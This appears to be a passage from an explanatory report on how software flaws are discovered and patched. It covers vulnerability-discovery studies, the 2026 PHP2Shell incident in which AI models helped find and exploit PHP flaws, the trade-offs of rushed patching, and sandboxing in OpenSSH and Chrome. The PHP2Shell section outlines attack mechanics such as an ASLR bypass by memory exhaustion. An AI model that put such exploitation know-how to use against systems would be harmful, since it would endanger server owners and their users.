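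A flat curve would also weaken the case for disclosing flaws. In the program with 18,000 flaws, a given flaw has only a 1% chance of discovery in ten years. Rescorla reasoned that if fixing flaws does not deplete the supply, others will almost never rediscover a particular flaw, so disclosing it only does harm. He acknowledged that the real chance of rediscovery is not zero, because some flaws are easy enough for several people to find.

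### No clear decline in four programs

Rescorla took his data from ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003. He followed single releases, because a product that keeps gaining new code also keeps gaining new flaws. He chose two commercial operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and two open-source ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. His data contained 39 to 111 flaws for each.

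He counted the discoveries in each quarter after release and found no statistically significant trend in any of the four. For Windows NT the count rose slightly, and the data were too irregular for him to fit the Goel-Okumoto curve. The best curve for Solaris implied that people would find half of its flaws in about eight years, but within the margin of error, the rate of discovery might not have declined at all.

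Rescorla then grouped flaws from a larger set of programs by the year in which they entered the software. Of the years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear fall in the rate of discovery. Pooling all 1,391 flaws produced a falling curve. The fitted value of 1/b was 48.6 months, so people would find half of the flaws within 2.8 years. His text, however, gives 2.5 years in one passage and about 3.5 years in another.

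The pooled data exaggerate the decline, as he pointed out. They mainly cover 1997 to 2002, so a program released in 2000 could contribute two-year-old flaws but no five-year-old ones. Old flaws would therefore look rare even if people kept finding them at a steady pace.

Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant pace of discovery, which is weaker than concluding that the pace was constant. FreeBSD's 39 flaws were found over about three years. If the pace had been falling by 20% a year, about 22 would be expected in the first half and 17 in the second, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. Windows NT and Solaris each had more than 100 flaws found over more than six years, so a decline that steep would probably have been visible in their data.

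### A slow decline in OpenBSD

The ICAT index was a poor guide to a flaw's age. People who reported flaws often checked only recent versions of a program, so the index could assign an old flaw to a new release. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) avoided this problem by using old versions of OpenBSD's source code to find when each flaw was introduced. The study covered fifteen versions of the system and 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005.

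They chose OpenBSD partly because its developers put security first. If even OpenBSD had shown no improvement, they would have expected none in less careful projects. But because OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful, an improvement there does not show that other software improves.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) had been present since the first version in the study. Code from that version still made up at least 61% of the lines in the last version, so it was not obviously worse than the code added later. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study period to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year.

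It was also slow. Half of the original flaws found by 2005 had taken more than 2.6 years to find, and the median for all the original flaws must be higher, because this figure excludes those still unknown then. The OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic's model found in 2026 entered the code in 1998, and nobody reported it during the study or for twenty years afterwards.

The Goel-Okumoto curve did not fit these data. Of the seven models that Ozment and Schechter tried, only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests. According to this model, people were finding an original flaw every 20 days at the start of the study and every 42 days at the end. Ozment and Schechter also used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

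The data show that discoveries slowed, but they cannot establish how many flaws remained. In the standard form of the logarithmic model, the pace of discovery is proportional to 1/(1 + ct), where t is time and c is a constant. The total number of discoveries grows more and more slowly but never reaches a limit. Extending such a curve from the two published rates for another seven and a half years adds about 50 flaws, more than the 42 estimated to remain.

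### Longer records

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 2020 and added Firefox. They collected 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox, and dated each one by finding the release that introduced the lines its patch changed. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines generally fell over time. In newly written code, it fluctuated without a clear trend. The improvement therefore seems to have come more from repairing inherited code than from better programming.

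Part of the decline may be an illusion. Half of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than 477 days, and a tenth lasted more than seven years. People had little time to find flaws added in 2019 before the data ended, so recent releases look cleaner than they are, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Firefox flaws had a shorter median life of 308 days, but many were still missing from the count. In April 2026 alone, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about a quarter of the number that Shi and colleagues had collected for nine years. The two totals follow different counting rules, but the later one is large enough to show that the decline did not mean Firefox was running out of flaws.

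*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long flaws last in 11 open-source projects. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* (2022) gives an average of four years overall, about two for Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and about seven for OpenSSL. Heartbleed lasted a little over two years, well below the OpenSSL average.

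When many new people start looking for flaws in a project, the average lifetime of flaws found there may rise for a while, because the newcomers uncover flaws that have been in the code for decades.

### The quiet period after release

The Goel-Okumoto model predicts that discoveries come fastest just after release, when a program has the most flaws. In 2010, Clark, Frei and colleagues reported in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that this is often wrong. They examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. In 431 releases (62%), the wait for the first publicly reported flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. They called the wait for the first flaw the "honeymoon", and its median length was 110 days.

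If flaws were discovered at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases by chance, so 62% is moderately higher than expected. But if discoveries slowed from the day of release, as the Goel-Okumoto model assumes, the figure should be below half.

Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period mainly to attackers needing time to learn how a new program works. Of the first flaws found, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they had already escaped notice in at least one release and were not easy mistakes in new code. The quiet period was also relatively shorter for these inherited flaws than for new ones, as one would expect if attackers already knew the old code.

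Programmers often reuse old code because they trust it more than new code. Clark and colleagues warn that reuse also gives attackers a head start. This is compatible with the decline in OpenBSD, because the number of flaws in old code can fall while searchers get better at finding those that remain. If the two effects are about equal, the rate of discovery stays flat. The supply of flaws could therefore have shrunk somewhat even where Rescorla's curves are flat.

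### What each further flaw costs

Records of reported flaws seldom show how hard people searched. With fuzzing, researchers can measure the effort directly. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs and recorded the time of each discovery. To calculate what more machines would have found, they divided the recorded times by the number of machines. If one machine found a flaw after 40 minutes, two would have found it after 20. This calculation ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so real searches would be somewhat slower.

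Twice as many machines can find the same flaws in half the time. Finding more flaws in the same time is far more expensive, because each doubling of the number of machines adds roughly the same number of discoveries. If k is the number added by each doubling, multiplying the machines by M yields

additional flaws = k × log₂(M).

If k is 1, finding one more flaw takes twice as many machines, finding five more takes 32 times as many, and finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many.

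Suppose, for example, that the easiest flaw in a program appears once in a million random inputs, the next once in two million, the next once in four million, and so on. Each time the fuzzer doubles its number of inputs, it should find about one more flaw. The total found grows logarithmically, as it does in the model that fitted the OpenBSD data. We would expect both results if flaws differ enormously in how hard they are to find.

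The rule favours a maker who searches first. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing in a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million machines, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month. But the maker would also need many more machines to find further flaws, so it cannot expect to find every flaw this way. An attacker with a different method may find flaws that the fuzzer would almost never reach.

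AI models that reason about code are such a method. They can reduce the cost of finding flaws like the one in FFmpeg, which fuzzers had missed for years, far more than additional fuzzing machines could.

AI searches probably have diminishing returns too. Most of Carlini and colleagues' runs on OpenBSD found nothing new. If one flaw turns up once in ten runs and another once in ten thousand, repeated searches will find new flaws less and less often, as happens with fuzzing. A better model may then make many of the hard flaws easy to find. In Firefox, Mythos Preview found about twelve times as many vulnerabilities as Claude Opus 4.6, although the searches differed in scope, so the better model may not explain the whole increase.

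### New code and faulty patches

Makers keep changing their software, so the stock of flaws can grow while people are reducing it. Suppose programmers introduce a new flaws each year, and each flaw in the stock S has a discovery rate of b. If makers fix flaws as soon as people find them, the stock changes by a − bS per year. It settles where additions and removals are equal, at

S = a / b.

If software gains 20 new flaws a year and people find 20% of the undiscovered flaws each year, the stock of undiscovered flaws settles at 100 and people find 20 every year. The number found each year stays flat even though searching keeps the stock small.

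If AI made each flaw ten times as easy to find, people in this example would find about 98 flaws in the first year, 31 in the second and 21 in the third. The stock would fall from 100 towards 10, and the number found each year would return to 20, because in the long run people cannot find more flaws than programmers introduce. A surge of discoveries that soon fades could therefore be a sign of success. If the surge continues for years, the old stock may be very large, or programmers may be adding flaws faster.

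AI also writes code. If it doubled the amount of new code without changing the number of flaws per line, the stock in the example would settle at 20 instead of 10, still below the original 100. New flaws would have to arrive ten times as fast to cancel out a tenfold improvement in searching. If AI-written code also became harder to understand, as Mozilla fears, each flaw might take longer to find, leaving a larger stock.

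While OpenBSD's developers removed 87 original flaws, new and altered code added at least 53 others. The amount of code alone did not predict how many flaws a version would add. Version 2.4 had the highest rate, with 33 known flaws per million new or altered lines, compared with an average of 6.6 for all the code. It introduced OpenSSL and a program for managing encryption keys. Security depends on both, so more people may have searched them for flaws.

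Patches can also contain mistakes, and in one analysis the reported share of faulty patches rose about eightfold. The effect of such a rise on the number of remaining flaws depends on the starting share. If a fraction q of all patches each introduces one new flaw, makers need on average 1/(1 − q) patches to reduce the total by one flaw. If q rose from 1% to 8%, that number would rise only from 1.01 to 1.09. If q rose from 10% to 80%, it would rise from 1.1 to 5, and most patches would be fixing flaws introduced by earlier patches. The same arithmetic applies to patches that fail to remove the original flaw. These are especially dangerous because users think they are protected, while attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

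### What the counts of 2026 measure

By 13 November 2026, the number of vulnerabilities published that year had passed 100,000. The jump in Firefox's fixes that April came largely from better searching, since programmers cannot have introduced so many flaws in a few months. A yearly count is roughly the number of undiscovered flaws multiplied by the fraction found that year, so better searching can raise the count even as fewer flaws remain.

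Earlier figures have the same problem. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested the idea that fixes should become rarer as vulnerabilities become fewer and harder to fix. They examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a program that runs web applications. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people submitting fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have been needed because more flaws were known, or extra people may have fixed flaws that would otherwise have waited.

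Falling counts can be just as misleading. Suppose a program has 20,000 flaws, each with an initial discovery rate of 0.1% a year, and search effort falls by about 18% a year. Searchers would find 18, 15, 12, 10 and 8 flaws in the first five years, the same as in the program with 100 flaws, but more than 19,900 would remain. Changes in counting rules, such as Mozilla's new way of listing memory bugs, can also create a trend.

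In November 2026 Linus Torvalds said that in one part of Linux, fixes were now outpacing reports. If so, the developers there are reducing their backlog of known flaws. His remark doesn't show whether the number of unknown flaws is also falling, because reports become rarer when people search less.

A better test would keep the search constant. A maker could run the same AI model, with the same budget, on each new version of a program and see whether it finds fewer flaws. A decline would show only that the flaws this model can find are running out, so the maker would also need a different kind of search to check for others.

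The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If one search finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are the same, the second search found half of the first search's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, then its 50 are half the total, which is about 100. This estimate is too low if both searches find mainly the easy flaws, as two AI models with similar training may well do.

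## Whether fixes reach users before attackers do

The patch interval is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given machine. The flaw is more dangerous during this interval than before it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and may exploit it before the machine's owner installs the patch.

Attackers often start quickly. The first recorded Heartbleed attack came within a day of the announcement. In June 2024 the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched a flaw that let strangers run commands on some Windows servers. CNews' *Исправленная «дыра» в PHP внезапно стала предметом массовой эксплуатации* (2025) reports that a security company published a demonstration exploit the next day, and that a ransomware group was using the flaw within 48 hours of the patch. Many server owners took much longer to install it. TechRadar's *Experts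 warn this critical PHP vulnerability* (2025) reports that in January 2025, seven months after the patch, decoy servers run by the company GreyNoise recorded attempts to exploit the flaw from 1,089 internet addresses.

### A weakness noticed in 2024

PHP's developers faced a much larger emergency in October 2026. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describes two vulnerabilities, which the press called PHP2Shell, that could let someone without a password run commands on the servers of websites that use PHP. About 70% of the websites whose server language is known use it.

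PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reaches the limit at the wrong moment, PHP stops with some of its internal data only half prepared, and its clean-up code then treats that data as valid. An attacker who gets the timing right can corrupt the server's memory. The other vulnerability is a use-after-free error. PHP can keep a record from one request after freeing the memory behind it, and a later request may make PHP use that record again.

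A person noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, although many reports credited AI with discovering the flaws. According to the developers' account in @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a programmer came across the problem while repairing faults that an outside audit had found. The work stalled because nobody knew of a practical way to attack the problem and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites. Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which funds development of the language, called the delay a "structural failure". Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* notes that the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

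Calif, a small American security company, began a new audit on 30 July 2026 using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (Adam and Volz, 2026, *What is PHP?*). On 11 August one of its researchers reported that the problem from 2024 allowed an attacker to run commands, and OpenAI reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another way to attack PHP on 24 August, and OpenAI added more on 18 September.

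Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* places the discovery in mid-August, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) dates the first report to 1 August. The date of 11 August is the most reliable because it comes from the people who received the reports.

The two reports made on the same day may be weaker evidence of rediscovery than they appear, because the searches behind them probably had a lot in common. The PHP Foundation called the reports independent, but Calif used OpenAI's model and is listed as a partner in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

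The model's main contribution was to turn a suspected weakness into a working attack. Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, said that a human had decided where to look. Wiz's researchers said in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that the exploit needed a chain of steps near the limit of what people could manage unaided. Software makers have often postponed repairs to flaws that nobody could exploit. Postponing them looks much riskier after PHP2Shell, because a better model may be able to exploit them.

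### The leak

The developers planned to release the fixes at 14:00 UTC on 22 October and gave them in advance to companies that package PHP for other users. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* combines the PHP Foundation's account of what happened next with records from Fastly's web-traffic filters.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers circulate on forums, without technical details |
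| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the release and moves it forward to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies spread |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that already contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

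Attackers could therefore study the fix for six hours before most owners could install it. At least one person may have known of the flaws even earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of them. By the release, 71 days had passed since Calif's report, and the developers had needed to tell more and more people about the flaws.

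### Why governments took sites offline

Some owners could not patch at once. Customers of shared hosting services had to wait for their provider, and others were waiting for a package for their system or still testing one. PHP published settings that made attacks harder, but Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) warns that the settings reduced the risk without removing it. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, filtered out the attacks it knew about.

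Disconnecting was the safest choice for operators who could not update immediately, because they could end a planned outage at any time but could not take back stolen data. The FBI recommended it to these operators, according to KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to consider it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also suggested suspending websites that were hard to patch. KJZZ's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program affecting 70% of websites* (2026) reports that dozens of British and Finnish government services went offline. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the site that carried its security guidance.

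### How much exploitation followed

Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. These counts exaggerate the danger. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and the senders had labeled about a third of them as defensive testing. Many of the other tools did not work.

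One obstacle was address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts a program's code and data in different places in memory each time it runs. An attacker who wants to redirect the program must first learn where its code is. On 24 October Adel Karimi, who works for the AI company Perplexity, saw attackers get past ASLR on his decoy servers. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* explains that they exhausted PHP's memory, obtained about 800 kilobytes of internal data, used it to work out the address of a function, and then sent a request that ran a command. They succeeded 35 times on three servers. Karimi had deliberately made the attack easier by running a single worker process on each server, so the method may not work reliably elsewhere.

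The US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had by then withdrawn its claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency.

Another security company, Dream, later said that Chinese attackers had breached 25 servers in a campaign that began on 23 October. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the attackers entered through Palo Alto firewalls running outdated software, then used a Linux flaw that had been public since May to gain full control. The whole sequence took less than 15 minutes. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro still described only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though others may be discovered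 later.

### How fast owners installed the fix

Censys, a company that scans the internet, tracked the patching by reading the version numbers that PHP services report. Nearly a week after the release, 11.2 million services ran a fixed version and 32.5 million ran a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). About 4.3 million services a day moved to a fixed version on 22 and 23 October. Only 346,000 did so in the 24 hours to the morning of 26 October, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*.

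The overall share of about a quarter combines two very different groups. Some 24 million services ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which PHP offered no ready-made release. Of the roughly 20 million on newer versions, 11 million (56%) were safe within five days. The true share may be higher, because Linux distributions often add a fix without changing the version number. About 60 million more services did not show their version, so Censys could not classify them.

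Most organisations take much longer than five days. An editorial in the Times Leader cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in 2025. It adds that many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws.

### What share of flaws attackers use

If attackers ignore most flaws, owners don't need to install most patches quickly. According to the same editorial, Google's threat-intelligence team found that monthly disclosures roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, and that attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), former White House adviser Michael Daniel puts the historical rate at 5% or 6% and sees no sign that it is rising.

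These figures can both be right. Google counted flaws that attackers had only had months to exploit, whereas a historical rate probably includes flaws first exploited years after disclosure. The growing number of disclosures also lowers the percentage. If the number of exploited flaws stayed the same while disclosures doubled, a rate of 5% would fall to 2.5%. That still leaves a large gap, so the two counts may also use different standards of evidence for exploitation. Google sees only some attacks, and nobody can count those that went unnoticed.

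Even the lower rate is not negligible for an owner. With 100,000 disclosures in a year, 0.2% is 200 exploited flaws and 5% is 5,000. Neither percentage measures damage, which depends heavily on a few flaws in very common software.

In a Reuters report published in The Indian Express, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, said that AI models tend to find exotic bugs that attackers would struggle to use. Other specialists in the report replied that models can now produce in hours exploits that once took an experienced professional weeks or months. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, adds that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run commands remotely. Stenberg could still be right, since a severe flaw can be very hard to exploit.

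PHP2Shell partly supports each side. Attackers had tools within hours, but known successes took two or three days to appear and remained rare. Skilled researchers did better, and by 25 October the security company Trail of Bits had an unpublished exploit that, according to its chief executive, worked against ordinary servers with ASLR switched on. When a flaw is hard to exploit, owners may therefore have days or weeks to patch it, but they cannot count on more time than that.

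### The cost of haste

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) recounts that the NCSC told organisations in May 2026 to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos had found. Michael Daniel advised small organisations to accept their suppliers' updates as fast as they could. He said that large companies used to test every patch at length before installing it but no longer have time.

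A patch can break the system it is meant to protect, and the risk grows with the number of patches. If each patch independently has a 1% chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs 100 has a 63% chance of at least one outage.

In November 2026 a series of outages drew attention to this risk. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) lists the causes that each organisation gave:

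- Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide for about a day. The company blamed, in part, a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November after a fault in its network.
- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments on 16 November.
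- Apple blamed an internal update for disruption on 17 November, and the NSA lost a classified network the same day during what it called routine maintenance.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the outages to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. The evidence for this is strongest at the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart properly, including at the agency, according to an account reposted in Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*. The FAA's failure looks different, since Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) names a contractor's router as the main suspected cause. It puts the cancellations at about 12,500 flights. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told the Los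 Angeles Times, in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), that nobody yet knew whether the failures had a common cause.

An earlier outage is much more clearly linked to haste. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare hurried to protect its customers from a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. It sent a configuration change to all its data centres at once, and the change cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare promised to introduce such changes in stages, as it already did with new software. A bad change then fails on a few machines first, but the other machines have to wait slightly longer for each change.

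### Weighing a bad patch against a late one

Michael Daniel described the choice as a 1% risk of breaking something against an attack that could cost $50 million. Making the decision also requires knowing how much an outage would cost and how likely an attack is. Suppose an outage would cost $2 million, and two weeks of testing would reduce the chance of one from 1% to 0.1%. Testing then saves 0.9% of $2 million, or $18,000 on average.

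The flaw stays open during those two weeks. Suppose that, if attackers use it at all, the organisation has a 1% chance of being compromised before it finishes testing.

| Chance that attackers use the flaw | Chance of a successful attack during testing | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.002% | $1,000 | Test first |
| 5% | 0.05% | $25,000 | Install at once |
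| 100%, because attacks have begun | 1% | $500,000 | Install at once |

The disagreement over exploitation rates therefore affects whether to delay an ordinary patch for testing, but not whether to delay one for a flaw that attackers are already using. The decision also depends on the cost of an outage. If that would be $100 million, as it might be for an air-traffic network, testing saves $900,000 and is worth the wait even during attacks, though the owner would need some other protection for those two weeks.

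### Machines that nobody patches

Some machines stay vulnerable no matter how much time their owners have to fix them. PHP published fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1 as source code, which owners must compile, and published no fixes for versions 5.4 to 7.3. Censys found about 1.6 million services still running PHP 5.6.40, which dates from 2019. Moving to a supported version can mean rewriting the website. Michael Daniel pointed out that the risk of keeping old software does not appear in a company's accounts until something goes wrong.

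Other owners do not know they have the flaw. Lowenstein Sandler warns that PHP also runs inside phone systems, firewalls and monitoring tools, where updating the visible application may leave the faulty PHP in place. The owner of such a device usually depends on its manufacturer for a patch, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business. Hal Pomeranz, a computer forensics expert, expected that many of these installations would never get a patch.

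Even a careful owner will often run software with a known flaw. If critical flaws in an organisation's software become public at random times, ten a year on average, and each stays unpatched for 45 days, an average of 1.23 are unpatched at any moment. The chance that there is at least one is then 1 − e^(−1.23), or 71%. Installing every patch within three days would reduce this to 8%. But if better searching raised the number of critical flaws to 50 a year, the chance would be 34% even with three-day patching. PHP needed another round of critical fixes within a month of PHP2Shell, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

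Defences therefore have to work while a known flaw is still open. In October, ASLR made the attack harder on machines that nobody had patched yet. Card said that the confirmed break-ins were mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Owners could have blocked that route without a patch by taking the simpler precaution of closing those pages to outsiders.

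## Containing a compromise inside one program or machine

An attacker who takes over a program can do whatever that program has permission to do. A photo viewer only needs to read photographs, but on many desktop computers it can also open the user's letters and connect to the internet. Designers limit the damage by taking away access a program doesn't need, and by dividing large programs so that the parts strangers can reach have as little access as possible.

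The idea goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing secure systems. The best known, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. Two others are that the protective part of a system should be small enough to inspect and that every access should be checked. Another, least common mechanism, is that users should share as few components as possible, because a flaw in a shared component can harm everyone who depends on it.

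### Splitting OpenSSH in two

Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and OpenBSD, made least privilege difficult because it distinguished mainly between ordinary users and a superuser who could do anything. A program that needed permission for one special operation usually got permission for all of them. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, showed how to limit the danger without changing the operating system.

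Their example was OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection. The server needs superuser powers throughout a session, for instance to prove its identity with a private key and to open a terminal for the user. It must also interpret complicated messages from strangers. One process (a running program whose memory the operating system protects from other programs) used to do both jobs, so a mistake in reading a message could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

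The new version starts two processes for each connection, a worker and a monitor. The worker handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused account, and the only directory it can access is empty and read-only. The monitor keeps the superuser privileges. When the worker needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks it, carries it out and returns the result. To prove the server's identity, for example, the worker sends a short digest of the connection's data and gets back a signature, so the private key never enters the worker's memory. In the servers that Heartbleed affected, the code that handled network traffic could read the private key.

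The monitor permits different requests at each stage of the login. At first the worker can request only some encryption parameters and one signature. Next it can check whether a user name is valid, and only then can it submit a password or other proof. If the worker sends any other request, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new worker with only that user's rights.

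Provos and colleagues examined five earlier flaws that had each let someone become superuser. Three could be exploited before login and were in the code that processed packets, a compression library from another project, and one of the login methods. With the split, an attacker who exploited any of these three would have controlled only the nearly powerless worker. The other two let a logged-in user become superuser, but with the split that user would have gained nothing.

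This was partly a fair test, because the designers could not have tailored the split to all five flaws. Provos announced the work in *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety* in March 2002, and the flaw in the login method became public that June. But all five flaws were in the old design, and an attacker who knew about the split would also look for a flaw in the monitor or the kernel. The researchers limited attacks on the monitor by keeping the list of permitted requests short and checking each request strictly. The worker can still call the kernel, however, and the researchers assumed that this interface was secure.

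After the split, 17,589 lines of OpenSSH code (68%) ran without privileges and 8,391 ran with them. If mistakes are spread evenly, about two thirds of new flaws would not give an attacker superuser powers. The split changed 950 of about 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. An average login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. According to its documentation, OpenSSH later made the split mandatory.

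### A browser, stage by stage

A web browser is harder to divide, because it runs code from every site its user visits. *Sandbox*, a design document for Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, says it is "nearly impossible" to reason about the combined behaviour of all the browser's parts. Chromium therefore puts the riskiest work in sandboxes. A renderer is a sandboxed process that runs a page's scripts and turns the page's code into what the user sees. The browser process acts as a broker. On Windows, it opens almost everything a renderer uses and passes it to the renderer, according to Chromium's documentation.

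At first this arrangement protected the computer but did not protect websites from each other. One renderer could hold pages from several sites, so a malicious page could embed a page from the user's bank and exploit a flaw to read it. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome changed this by locking each renderer to a single site, so that an embedded page from another site now gets its own process.

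Running each site in a separate process does not fully protect its data, because any page may load images and scripts from other sites. A malicious page could request the user's bank statement as if it were an image. The image would fail to appear, but the statement would already be in the memory of the process running the malicious page. Chrome therefore inspects responses from other sites and withholds those it can confirm are web pages or common kinds of data file.

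The browser process also tracks which site each renderer belongs to, and refuses a renderer's requests for another site's login cookies, saved passwords or camera permission. A renderer that is working normally never makes these requests, so the browser can treat such a request as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can reach | What remains protected |
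|---|---|---|
| A script on a page | What any web page may use | The rest of the renderer's memory |
| The renderer | That site's data, and images and scripts from other sites | The user's files and most data from other sites |
| The browser process | Everything the user can reach, including files and accounts | The kernel and other users' files |
| The kernel | Everything on the machine | Data that exists only elsewhere |

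An attacker usually starts from their own site, so taking over its renderer yields little of value. The next target, the main browser process, is much more valuable because, as Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* notes, it runs without a sandbox. An attacker can also skip the browser process by exploiting a kernel flaw reachable from the renderer.

Reis and colleagues found that Chrome's Site Isolation, subject to its known limits, would have contained 94 flaws reported from 2014 to 2018 that let one site read another's pages. Chrome received two reports of such flaws in the six months after Site Isolation's release, compared with nine in the six months before. If the underlying rate of reports had not changed, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Some of the drop may also have come from researchers losing interest in these flaws once they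 became less useful.

Chrome's Site Isolation provided better evidence by limiting attacks that nobody had planned for. Spectre and Meltdown, published in January 2018, exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, and can reveal a program's memory even if its code has no flaw. Chrome's developers had begun Site Isolation years earlier to contain ordinary flaws in renderers. It keeps most data from other sites out of a malicious page's process, so it also limited what these attacks could read there. It cannot stop the variants that read across processes or from the kernel.

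### Chrome's Rule of 2

Chrome's developers also need to decide where new code should run. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows code to have at most two of three dangerous properties: handling untrustworthy input, being written in a language without memory safety, and having high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019. In March 2019, all but about five of Chromium's 130 public critical flaws were obviously caused by misused memory.

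PNG is a complicated image format, and its C decoder has had memory flaws. Chrome can decode a PNG picture in a sandboxed process and pass a plain grid of pixels to the privileged process. An attacker who takes over the decoder can then send the privileged process only data in that simple form. Chrome could instead use a decoder written in a memory-safe language, or require cryptographic proof that the picture comes from a trusted organisation.

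The rule makes any single flaw less damaging, but does not prevent flaws. The Chromium project makes an exception for unpacking messages between processes, where it accepts the risk of using C++ because speed matters so much. It also acknowledges that some older code breaks the rule. For example, its network process on Windows is written in C++ and handles a lot of untrustworthy data, but has no sandbox by default.

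### The arithmetic of layers

Attackers respond to layered defences with exploit chains. Firefox also gives each website its own sandboxed process, but Mozilla says that "no layer is bulletproof" and that attackers try to combine flaws in the rendering code with flaws in the sandbox.

Suppose a system has three layers, and the chances that an attacker can defeat them in a given year are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

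0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005,

or once in 200 years on average. But if the same method defeats all three, the chance can be as high as 0.1, or once in ten years. It can't be higher, because an attacker must still defeat the strongest layer.

Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the yearly chance that one method defeats everything, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the chances that the layers fail separately when no such method exists. Then

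P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃.

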